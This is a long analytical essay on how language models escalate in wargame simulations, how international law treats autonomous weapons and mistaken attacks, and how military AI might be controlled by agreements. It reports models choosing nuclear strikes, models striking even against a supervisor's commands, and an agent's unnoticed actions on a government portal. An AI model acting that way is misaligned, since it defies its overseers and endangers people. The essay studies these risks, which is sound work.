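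A short test can miss a model's rare extreme choices and make it look safe. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, about one in 500 of GPT-3.5's actions was a nuclear attack. If each action carried that risk independently, a test of 100 actions would have about an 82% chance of including no nuclear attack.

Users can usually reduce the inconsistency by lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into each answer. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1. But a lower setting might only make the model repeat a bad answer, and it would hide how close the model had been to giving a different one. It seems better to ask several times and show the user how the answers differ, though a commander with two minutes to decide might still look at only one.

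### Whether the results apply outside the simulations

Many of these scenarios arguably invite escalation. Payne gave the models urgent threats, rewarded the more aggressive side with territory, and offered no prize for a compromise. Winning was the only way to succeed, so it is less surprising that no model made concessions. Even Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario gave some countries the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it.

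This criticism applies much more to how far the models escalated than to how they differed from each other. All of Payne's models played under the same rules, but when GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about protecting alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini quickly threatened cities. These are single games, so luck may explain some of the contrast.

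Wording also affects the results. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These increased nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The language a model reasons in can have a larger effect. According to Jensen and colleagues, a 2026 study by Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

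Sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust both the models and any single percentage from these experiments. Officers in a real crisis would describe it in different ways, and a frightened officer might well write that the country's survival was at stake. If such a phrase changes the model's recommendation, the model may reinforce the officer's fear.

Another objection is that the models have nothing at stake. This matters less for them than for human volunteers, since a model would have nothing more to lose in a real crisis. But a model might respond differently to a prompt that looks like a game, such as a story about State Alpha and State Beta, than to intelligence reports about real countries. Jensen and colleagues used real countries, but in general situations without current alliances.

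Comparisons with people are scarce too. *Human vs. Machine* made one, which Jensen and colleagues summarise as evidence that models can be more aggressive than experts. Neither their benchmark nor Payne's tournament had human participants. Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more readily than real leaders have since 1945, but people playing by the same rules might also have used them readily.

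No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep that decision. The experiments in which models play heads of state therefore test a role that models are not known to have. The benchmark of recommendations is closer to how governments might use a model, because military planners also give leaders a short list of options. But it measures only the model's recommendations, and their effect depends on how people act on them. Horowitz and Kahn's experiments suggest that some people would accept such advice too easily, but the participants in those experiments were identifying aircraft. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of such advice on real decisions to future research.

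### Training and instructions

Models may escalate because of the text they were trained on. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, so models trained on this work may have learned the same emphasis. Payne similarly notes that much of Cold War strategic literature treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. There is little direct evidence for either explanation, because AI companies disclose little about their training data.

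Dramatic texts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rivera and colleagues cite research, done well before language models were used in wargames, which found that games relying heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. One proposed reason is that the computers gave too little weight to harms that are hard to quantify, such as the moral harm of using nuclear weapons.

If training is part of why models escalate, more training might reduce escalation. GPT-4-Base chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, whereas GPT-4 never did. The main difference between them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer. This is the strongest evidence that training can reduce escalation, but the two models also differed in other ways. GPT-4-Base was worse at following instructions, and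 Rivera and colleagues had to give it less of the game's history. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had similar training to GPT-4 and still launched nuclear attacks.

Payne thinks that this kind of training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute limit. It held back in games with no deadline, and escalated when a deadline made defeat look certain. Even then it never chose all-out nuclear war, and it described its attacks as avoiding civilians. His explanation fits the results, but only OpenAI could check whether the training was responsible.

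Telling a model not to escalate may not stop it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study by Xu and others that tested 12 models, most of them newer than those Rivera and colleagues tested. In its simulations, models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands, and models with better reasoning were not reliably safer. An instruction is therefore a weaker safeguard than a system in which the model can't carry out the action. Rivera and colleagues built such a limit into their simulation, where a country without nuclear weapons couldn't launch a nuclear attack whatever the model chose.

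## How the law treats unpredictable weapons and unintended attacks

Legal limits depend on governments, unlike the limit in Rivera and colleagues' simulation, which worked because software enforced it. Two bodies of law apply when software chooses or recommends an attack. International humanitarian law governs how armed forces fight during a conflict, whichever side started it. The UN Charter governs when one state may use force against another. A state can obey one and break the other, so an uncrewed patrol vessel that mistakenly fires on a rival's coastguard cutter raises separate questions under each.

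### Foreseeing what a weapon will do

The most relevant rules of humanitarian law are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Their fullest treaty version is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

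The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A commander therefore has to know roughly what a weapon will hit. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, Klare (2019) gives the example of armed pickup trucks covered with tarpaulins. He thought a veteran might tell them from civilian trucks but a robot probably couldn't. Both software and camouflage have improved since then.

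Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Klare describes it as using no more force than necessary, a common paraphrase but a different test. The treaty rule compares forecasts of harm and advantage. Suppose a weapon kills 20 civilians on average each time it hits the wrong object. If that happens in 1% of attacks, the expected toll is 0.2 deaths per attack, and if it happens in 30%, the expected toll is 6. Commanders don't reduce the rule to arithmetic like this, but a commander who has no idea which error rate applies has no basis for saying that the harm won't be excessive.

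The law requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The duty to call off an attack is especially hard to meet when a weapon has lost contact with its operator.

Suppose the patrol vessel from the earlier example belongs to a country at war and operates among fishing boats. Its classifier is right 99% of the time, but about ten in every eleven boats it flags are harmless because real attacks are rare. A navy that knew this and still let the vessel fire without a further check could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify its targets. If civilian traffic had left the strait and half of all approaching boats were hostile, only one in a hundred flagged boats would be harmless, and the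 navy would have a much better defence. Whether it is lawful to use the same vessel and software therefore depends on what the navy knows about the place.

### Reviewing weapons before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States also reviews weapons, as a matter of its own policy.

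A review of the patrol vessel would need to set conditions on its use. Reviewers might approve it for a closed strait but forbid its use among fishing boats, and the value of their approval would depend on the navy following those conditions. A software update could also make the review out of date. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* examines when AI tools that continue to learn should get a new review, using reviews of cyber weapons, which also change over time, for guidance.

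Decision support systems may escape review altogether. The software that fires the vessel's gun is plainly part of a weapon, but a government can argue that software which only recommends targets is a source of information, like a map. The counterargument is that such software can be part of a method of warfare if it largely determines what a force attacks. This seems right for a system that ranks thousands of targets, but the treaty doesn't settle the matter. Armed forces also often acquire these tools outside the process they use for weapons, as Persi Paoli and colleagues warned.

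A review limited to the missile that hit the school in Minab could not have revealed that a database still listed the school as a military site. Reviewers of the targeting system might have asked whether anything checked for old records. Without such a review, the rules on distinction and precautions still apply to a commander who accepts the system's recommendation, but nobody will have examined the system for general flaws before people start to rely on it.

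### Who answers for the harm

Legality, as UNIDIR uses the term, means little unless somebody answers for violations, and software can't stand trial, pay compensation or promise not to repeat a violation. States accepted in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. That principle was still in the draft that governments were negotiating in March 2026, according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons. But the principle doesn't identify which human is accountable.

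No one may be criminally responsible for an unintended attack, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An officer who sent out an autonomous patrol vessel after careful tests has probably committed no crime if it attacks a harmless boat, but an officer who knew that most of the boats it flagged were harmless is much more likely to be criminally liable.

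It is easier to hold a state responsible. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The breach need not be intentional unless the particular rule requires intent, as the ban on genocide does. The conduct of a state's armed forces counts as its own even when they exceed their orders. Since the navy chose to deploy the vessel, its government would struggle to argue that the shot was not attributable to the state. A state can't plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control, for a risk it has accepted, and the navy knew that its software sometimes misclassified boats.

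### What government experts agreed in September 2026

In early September 2026, government experts agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The text, which Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes as non-binding, contains "elements" for a possible future instrument. In November, governments gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

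The September definition covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Frank Sauer had warned against defining a separate category of hardware, because almost any weapon could have autonomous functions. He argued that regulators should ask which functions a human still performs. The definition partly follows this approach, because it concerns what a system can do.

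Just before the experts adopted the text, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how they understood the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that it depends on a system's capability, not on the purpose it was designed for. He also distinguished between a particular group of targets that people have picked out, such as one formation of ships, and a general class from which the system chooses its own targets. A system that chooses from a class falls under the definition. The patrol vessel therefore seems to qualify, because its navy authorised it to fire on hostile boats in general and left it to find them. A Ukrainian drone that steers itself towards a target its pilot has chosen probably doesn't, and nor does software that only advises a captain.

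The text also requires control and human judgment, so that users can comply with the law that applies in armed conflict. At a meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Italian delegate said that people can exercise this control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the text neither sets a new legal standard nor demands constant human control. It also said that a weapon could act within limits a human had authorised earlier, for instance to protect itself. On that reading, the patrol vessel's navy might meet the requirement just by approving the rule for opening fire beforehand. Other governments don't have to accept Türkiye's reading, but the text may be loose enough to allow it.

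To reduce risk, the text lists measures for various stages of a weapon's life. In den Bosch says these measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A July draft went further and required such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law. The final version drops all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version also drops references to design and development.

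The loss of the word "predictable" matters less than it might appear, because understanding a weapon's expected effects requires being able to predict them to some extent. The loss of the words "reliable" and "traceable" may matter more. A navy could understand that its vessel misidentifies one harmless boat in a hundred and deploy it anyway. If the vessel kept no record of why it fired, investigators might never learn the reason.

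The experts also left out some questions about reviewing modified weapons, which is a large omission for weapons that depend on frequently updated software. France listed these reviews among the missing elements, and the United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should conduct them.

### Whether unpredictable weapons need a new ban

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated this demand in November. In its August working paper, the ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. For example, a machine might fail to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering.

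It would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose status doesn't depend on how they are being used. It gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

The United States holds that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Its policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Reuters reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. At the September meeting, the American delegate proposed that experts keep clarifying how existing law applies and that states voluntarily tell each other how they implement it. Russia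 added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

The two sides are closer on unpredictable weapons than this suggests. The July draft banned autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, and the ICRC described this as putting an existing prohibition into practice. Nobody in the debate claims that a weapon with completely unforeseeable effects is lawful. They disagree about who decides how much predictability is enough. If each state decides for itself, a navy under pressure can settle for very little predictability. A treaty would give governments a shared standard to hold each state to, but it would probably use words like "sufficiently predictable", which states could still interpret generously. The ICRC's case is stronger for its limits on targets, which would add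 to existing law and are easier to apply than a standard of predictability.

Those limits would only partly cover the patrol vessel. A ban on weapons that target people might not apply to it, because it targets boats, even though they have people aboard. The rule limiting targets to those that are military by nature would help more, because it would bar the vessel from firing on fishing boats and probably on a coastguard cutter doing police work.

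### A shot in peacetime

The patrol vessel actually fired in peacetime, when humanitarian law generally doesn't apply. The shot might not count as starting an armed conflict either, because the ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention excludes incidents that result from a mistake, although the state may still be responsible for them. The September text would be little help, because the experts narrowed it from all international law to humanitarian law. The scenarios in UNIDIR's (2026) field manual, which helps states apply the law to autonomous weapons, are also set in armed conflicts. The main negotiations on autonomous weapons therefore largely leave out incidents that happen before a war, which matter most for crisis stability.

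The UN Charter does apply. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Neither article mentions intent. Some lawyers argue that force in the Charter's sense has to be deliberate, since otherwise every stray shell would violate the most important rule of international law. Others consider only what happened, whether or not it was intended. Even if the first group is right, the navy's government is still responsible for killing two sailors and violating the immunity that government ships have from interference by other states, and it would very likely owe compensation.

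An armed attack is a narrower category than a use of force. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1986, when Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. The United States claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbours. The Court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, judged by their "scale and effects", and that a "mere frontier incident" is not one. It also considered Nicaraguan raids into Honduras and Costa Rica, but said it knew too little about their circumstances and possible motives to decide whether they were armed attacks. This suggests that motive can matter, at least when the scale of an incident leaves room for doubt, as it would with a single shot that kills two people.

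The Court came closer to the question of intent in its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit a tanker flying the American flag in Kuwaiti waters, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. It attacked more platforms in April 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship. The Court rejected the claim of self-defence in both cases, because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for an armed attack. (Iran's claim for compensation also failed, on separate grounds.)

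The Court said the missile was fired from too far away to be aimed at that particular tanker, and must have been set to hit some target in the area. It also found no proof that whoever laid another mine had the "specific intention" of harming American ships. If an armed attack requires an intention to harm a particular state, autonomous weapons make an armed attack harder to prove, because they too hit whatever matches their settings. That rule would be perverse, because a government could avoid blame by releasing weapons without aiming them. Many lawyers therefore read the passage as a comment on the weak evidence in this case, which arose from a war where both sides were endangering neutral ships. The Court also accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence.

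The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, discusses spying that unexpectedly causes serious damage. Most of the experts who wrote it thought that whether this was an armed attack depended only on its scale and effects, not on intent. But they added that any response would still have to be necessary. This is probably the most sensible approach to the patrol vessel too, because it lets the victim stop an unintended attack but not punish it.

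### Whether the victim may hit back

Self-defence has to be necessary to stop or prevent an attack, and proportionate to it. If the patrol vessel keeps firing, the cutter or a nearby warship has a strong case for disabling it, even if a software error caused the firing. Bombing the vessel's home port the next day would be much harder to justify, because the shooting would have stopped by then and international law prohibits armed reprisals meant as punishment.

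The rival government's one good reply is that other vessels with the same software are still on patrol and could fire at any moment. The navy can answer by recalling or disarming those vessels where the rival can see it. Doing so weakens the rival's case for self-defence, even if the rival thinks the shot was deliberate, because the vessels no longer pose a threat.

If the shot was not grave enough to be an armed attack, the Nicaragua judgment allows the victim "proportionate counter-measures". The victim could, for instance, suspend a fishing agreement until it receives compensation. The International Law Commission's articles rule out force in such measures, but Bruno Simma, one of the judges in *Oil Platforms*, argued that a state could use limited force against an attack below the threshold. The United States goes further and has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.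 On that view, the same mistaken shot would give Washington a right to respond with force that many other governments wouldn't have under the Court's reasoning.

### Honest mistakes

The navy might argue that it was the one acting in self-defence, because its vessel reasonably mistook the swerve for an attack. Humanitarian law usually judges commanders on the information they had at the time, so a reasonable mistake can excuse a wartime attack. It is less clear that a mistake can excuse a state's first use of force. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court called the test of necessity "strict and objective", which leaves little room for honest mistakes, although the Court wasn't ruling on a mistake of this kind.

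State practice on unintended attacks is not much clearer than the law. The United States said the *Vincennes* acted in self-defence when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability. Pakistan did not claim a right to strike back after India accidentally launched a missile in 2022.

The argument from mistake is weaker when software makes the error. The *Vincennes*' captain held a false belief, and lawyers could ask whether it was reasonable. The patrol vessel has no beliefs in the legal sense, so lawyers have to ask whether its navy acted reasonably in deploying it with that threshold in that strait. If the navy's own tests showed that the vessel would classify one harmless approach in a hundred as hostile, the navy had accepted such errors in advance.

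The rival government can also make a mistake, by taking the shot for the start of a war and attacking the navy's bases. It would then have to prove that it suffered an armed attack and that its response was necessary, but the navy holds much of the evidence about the shot in the vessel's records. Both governments could break the law although neither wanted a fight. A court might eventually rule that they did, but the judges in *Oil Platforms* ruled 15 years after the last of the attacks, and the rival government might have to decide how to respond within hours.

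## What makes controls on military AI workable

A control can prevent immediate retaliation only if it exists before the patrol vessel fires and both governments want it enough to obey it, which is what UNIDIR means by efficacy. A court ruling 15 years later would come too late. Nobody has much experience controlling military AI, but states have tried to restrain new weapons since at least 1868.

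### Desirability and feasibility

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare many of these attempts and explain the results by two factors, desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a control depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value. A weapon can count as horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately, or tempts states to strike first. Feasibility is whether states can make the restraint work, which depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it and check that others do, and how many countries have to take part.

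A weapon's military value often decides whether states accept controls on it. The great powers have renounced chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful politically.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Germany used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back on anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. States show restraint mostly because they fear their enemies will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

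An enemy may respond in kind to an accidental violation as well as a deliberate one, which is a problem for controls on military AI. Restraint on bombing cities ended in 1940 after German bombers hit London by mistake. Suppose two navies agree to keep their uncrewed vessels 500 metres away from crewed ships, and software breaks the rule by mistake in one encounter out of 10,000. With 20 encounters a day, an accidental violation would happen about every 500 days. The first one could end the agreement unless the navies had also agreed on how to handle such violations.

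### A ban that held and a rule that failed

A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban was desirable because governments considered permanent blindness cruel and armies had other ways to disable a soldier. It was also feasible because it applies in all circumstances and depends on what a laser is for, not on its power or design. Better lasers therefore haven't made it obsolete. By contrast, a poison gas ban adopted before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so it technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

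Lamberth and Scharre count the laser ban as a success so far, but it was an easy case, since states gave up very little.

The rules for submarines failed. They required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew to safety before sinking it. Drowning civilian sailors seemed horrible, but Germany hoped that sinking merchant ships would force Britain out of the First World War. The rules were clear enough, but following them was dangerous because even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink a surfaced submarine. Germany tried to comply at first and then gave up. States reaffirmed the rules in 1930 and 1936, but in the Second World War both Germany and the United States sank merchant ships without warning.

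A rule that a human must approve every shot could fail in the same way. If the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs approval cannot fire, just as a submarine that surfaced was an easy target. Governments might obey the rule in peacetime and abandon it in a major war. Obeying it in peacetime would still help crisis stability, because a mistaken shot could start a war.

Lamberth and Scharre's framework explains past results better than it predicts new ones, because states often learn a weapon's military value only by using it. By then their forces may depend on it, which makes it harder to ban. The framework does suggest that a ban on all military AI is hopeless, because AI is a general-purpose technology with no agreed definition. Lamberth and Scharre compare such a ban to nineteenth-century states agreeing not to industrialise. Controls would have to target particular uses of AI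 instead.

### Inspections that reveal too much

When two rivals both want a limit, each still has to know that the other is obeying it. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that they threaten the security of the inspected state. An inspector who counts missiles at a base also learns where the base is and how to attack it.

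Some invented numbers show how this can rule out a deal that both sides want. Let *s* be the share of a rival's sites that inspectors visit, and suppose they catch cheating with probability *s*. A cheat gains 4 if nobody notices and loses 6 if inspectors catch it, so on average cheating brings

4(1 − *s*) − 6*s* = 4 − 10*s*.

A state therefore gains by cheating unless inspectors visit at least 40% of sites. But inspections also expose a state's weaknesses. If the agreement is worth 5 to each state, and inspecting a share *s* of its sites does it 10*s* of harm, it will accept inspections of up to 50% of its sites. A deal is therefore possible if inspectors visit between 40% and 50% of sites.

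Now suppose the agreement limits software, and a cheating state can change its code after the inspectors leave, so they catch it only half as often. The inspectors would have to visit at least 80% of sites, but no state would accept visits to more than 50%. If reading the code also exposes twice as much, for instance by showing what would fool a targeting system, states would accept visits to at most 25%.

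### Four ways to check software

Observers cannot see a system's level of autonomy from outside, and a state can copy or update software far more easily than it can build another missile. Lamberth and Scharre consider four ways to address these problems.

Inspectors could examine the software. To catch later changes, they could install devices that monitor it continuously and report any update. But if a navy fixed a fault just before a conflict, the device would report the change, and a rival might conclude that the navy was breaking the agreement. Alternatively, states could build the permitted behaviour into chips that nobody can rewrite. That would make cheating harder but dangerous errors slower to fix.

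States could instead limit visible features, such as size, range or payload. Cold War treaties sometimes banned whole classes of missile because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Similarly, states that feared swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including those with human pilots. Such a ban would be much easier to verify but much less desirable, since small drones are so useful in Ukraine.

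Regulating visible behaviour works best for the patrol vessel. A rule could set how close it may come to other ships and what warnings it must give before firing, whatever software it runs. But an update could change the vessel's behaviour overnight, and the approach doesn't work for decision support or nuclear command, where a rival can't observe the behaviour.

Finally, states could restrict the specialised chips used to train the largest AI models. These are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But a trained model needs far less computing power to run than to train, and people can steal or leak it. Training also needs less computing power over time. The amount needed to reach a given standard on one image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a rate that would reduce it to about a hundredth in five years. Chip controls might slow the spread of the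 most capable models, but they would do little about a small classifier that tells hostile boats from harmless ones.

### Civilian technology and private firms

Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why AI is hard to control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) focus instead on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely a technology is integrated into armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who can't distinguish the uses need more intrusive access, which exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and it is widely integrated. A program that recognises boats can help a coastguard find shipwrecked sailors or help a gun find a target, and inspecting it may also reveal how a company's commercial products work.

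Companies also make the kinds of decisions about AI that only governments could make about nuclear weapons. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules. A government could sign an agreement in good faith, and a company could then release a model that undermined it.

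A company can also set stricter limits on military AI than its government does. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, Anthropic's terms required a human in the loop, and the Trump administration pushed the company to drop the requirement. Such terms can restrain a military for a while, but they are a weak substitute for an agreement between states. The military can go to another supplier, and a rival government has no reason to rely on a contract it can't see or enforce.

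### What each measure would have to achieve in a crisis

Many proposals for military AI avoid the verification problem because they are confidence-building measures, a looser kind of arms control that doesn't limit capabilities. These measures are usually voluntary, so they are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that the Vienna Document, a European agreement, calls for. But *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that a state's departure from what others have come to expect can itself be an early warning.

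The table compares two Cold War measures with four proposals for AI.

| Measure | What it would have to achieve in a crisis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Deliver an explanation before the other side responds | The other side may not answer or believe it |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Stop crews from making moves that look like attacks | It can't stop a government that wants a clash |
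| Autonomous incidents agreement | Make uncrewed craft behave recognisably | Nobody can see whether software or a person is in control |
| Limits on where systems operate | Keep armed systems away from places where errors are most dangerous | States often want the systems in those places |
| Testing standards | Make errors rarer before the crisis begins | A rival can't easily check the tests |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Let a person refuse to act on a false alarm | The person may believe the alarm |

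The hotline between Washington and Moscow has the longest record. The two governments set it up after the Cuban missile crisis and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards it. That message had a good chance of working because Soviet forces could watch the aircraft movements it explained. A message that software had malfunctioned would be much harder to check.

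A hotline might also help a government check its own information by asking the other side about it. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. The article doesn't explain how close they came, so this is weak evidence about the size of the danger.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement required American and Soviet warships to avoid collisions and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other. The two navies met regularly to discuss violations. Horowitz says the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. In 1988, Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

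Writing for CNAS in 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It might, for example, require the patrol vessel to identify itself as uncrewed, sound a warning and wait 30 seconds before firing, which would give the cutter's crew time to turn away. Software might follow such rules better than people, who may want to show off to a rival crew. But an attacker who knew about the delay could use it to strike first, so a navy that expected a real attack would be tempted to remove it.

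Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also sees a problem with sharing information to make AI safer, because it might improve a rival's weapons. A method that stops a classifier from misidentifying fishing boats, for example, might also help it find warships. The United States developed coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, and a government could share that kind of technology without making a rival's weapons more powerful. Horowitz would like an equivalent for AI, but says it is technically unclear how one would work.

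CNAS also proposed areas that are off limits to autonomous systems. States have accepted geographic limits before, such as the bans on military bases in Antarctica and nuclear weapons on the seabed, but few of them badly wanted weapons there. In a disputed strait, by contrast, a navy sends uncrewed vessels to press its claim. A ban would also have to cover every armed uncrewed vessel, since a rival couldn't tell which were autonomous.

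Testing standards would make errors rarer, but perhaps not rare enough. In the earlier example, about ten in every eleven boats the patrol vessel flagged were harmless. If better testing cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, about half of the flagged boats would still be harmless. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't justify firing without a further check.

Human control of nuclear launch requires the least cooperation, because a state that keeps a person in charge reduces its own risk of launching by mistake, whatever its rival does. Human control would also reassure the rival, if the rival believed it was in place. But Horowitz warns that states unsure of their second-strike capability, which he expects to be the most tempted to automate, may refuse to promise it. The states most willing to sign an agreement may therefore be those least tempted to automate.

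### What Sisson and Jiang propose

In September 2026, the think tank Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, with proposals by Melanie Sisson, one of its fellows, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts.

The Straits Times reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, either Washington or Beijing might take the term to mean that an officer approves each attack, while the other takes it to mean that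 an officer approved the software a year ago.

These rules could make an accident harder to explain. If both governments have promised that only humans will start such attacks, a government that discovers one has more reason to think a human ordered it. The attacker would have to admit either that it meant to attack or that it had failed to control its software as promised. But that prospect also gives each government a good reason to keep its cyber agents away from nuclear networks.

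Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third option may be the most useful, because a government is unlikely to know within minutes why its software did something. OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agent had done to Australia's Medicare portal. An immediate claim of malfunction would probably be a guess or a lie, so the other side would have more reason to believe a caller who says "we are investigating, and we have shut the system down".

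Crisis communication also requires somebody to answer. Carla Freeman, an expert on China at Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Letting duty officers send a few standard messages without permission would be faster, but Beijing would have to give junior officers more freedom than they have now.

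Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when The Straits Times reported them, although the two agreed later that month to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Whether a rival would believe "it was the machine"

When governments mistrust each other, an explanation for a system failure is less useful, even if it arrives in time. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may increasingly read system failures as signs of hostile intent.

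How much an explanation should change a rival's mind depends on how often a guilty government would give the same one. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the vessel's shot was accidental. A government whose software really failed would always say so, and one that had ordered the shot would claim a failure 90% of the time. After hearing the claim, the rival should put the chance of an accident at

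0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9),

or about 53%. The explanation has achieved almost nothing.

The government's claim that the shot was an accident would be more convincing if it also did something it would rather avoid, such as recalling every vessel with the same software and handing over the firing records. Suppose 80% of governments that had an accident would do this, but only 10% of those that had ordered the shot. If the government did it, the chance that the shot was an accident would rise to about 89%. All these figures are invented, but they show why an agreement should settle in advance what a government must do after an incident. It could require each vessel to carry a sealed recorder, like an airliner's, so that nobody could rewrite the records afterwards. Coe and Vaynman's problem applies here too, because the records might show a rival how to defeat the vessel.

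A more credible excuse is also more tempting to abuse. If recalling a few vessels reliably prevented retaliation, a government might accept having to do so in order to sink a rival's ship. If half of the governments that ordered such a shot then apologized and recalled vessels, instead of 10%, the chance that an apologetic government was telling the truth would fall from 89% to about 62%. A government could also use a hotline to claim an accident and delay the response to a real attack.

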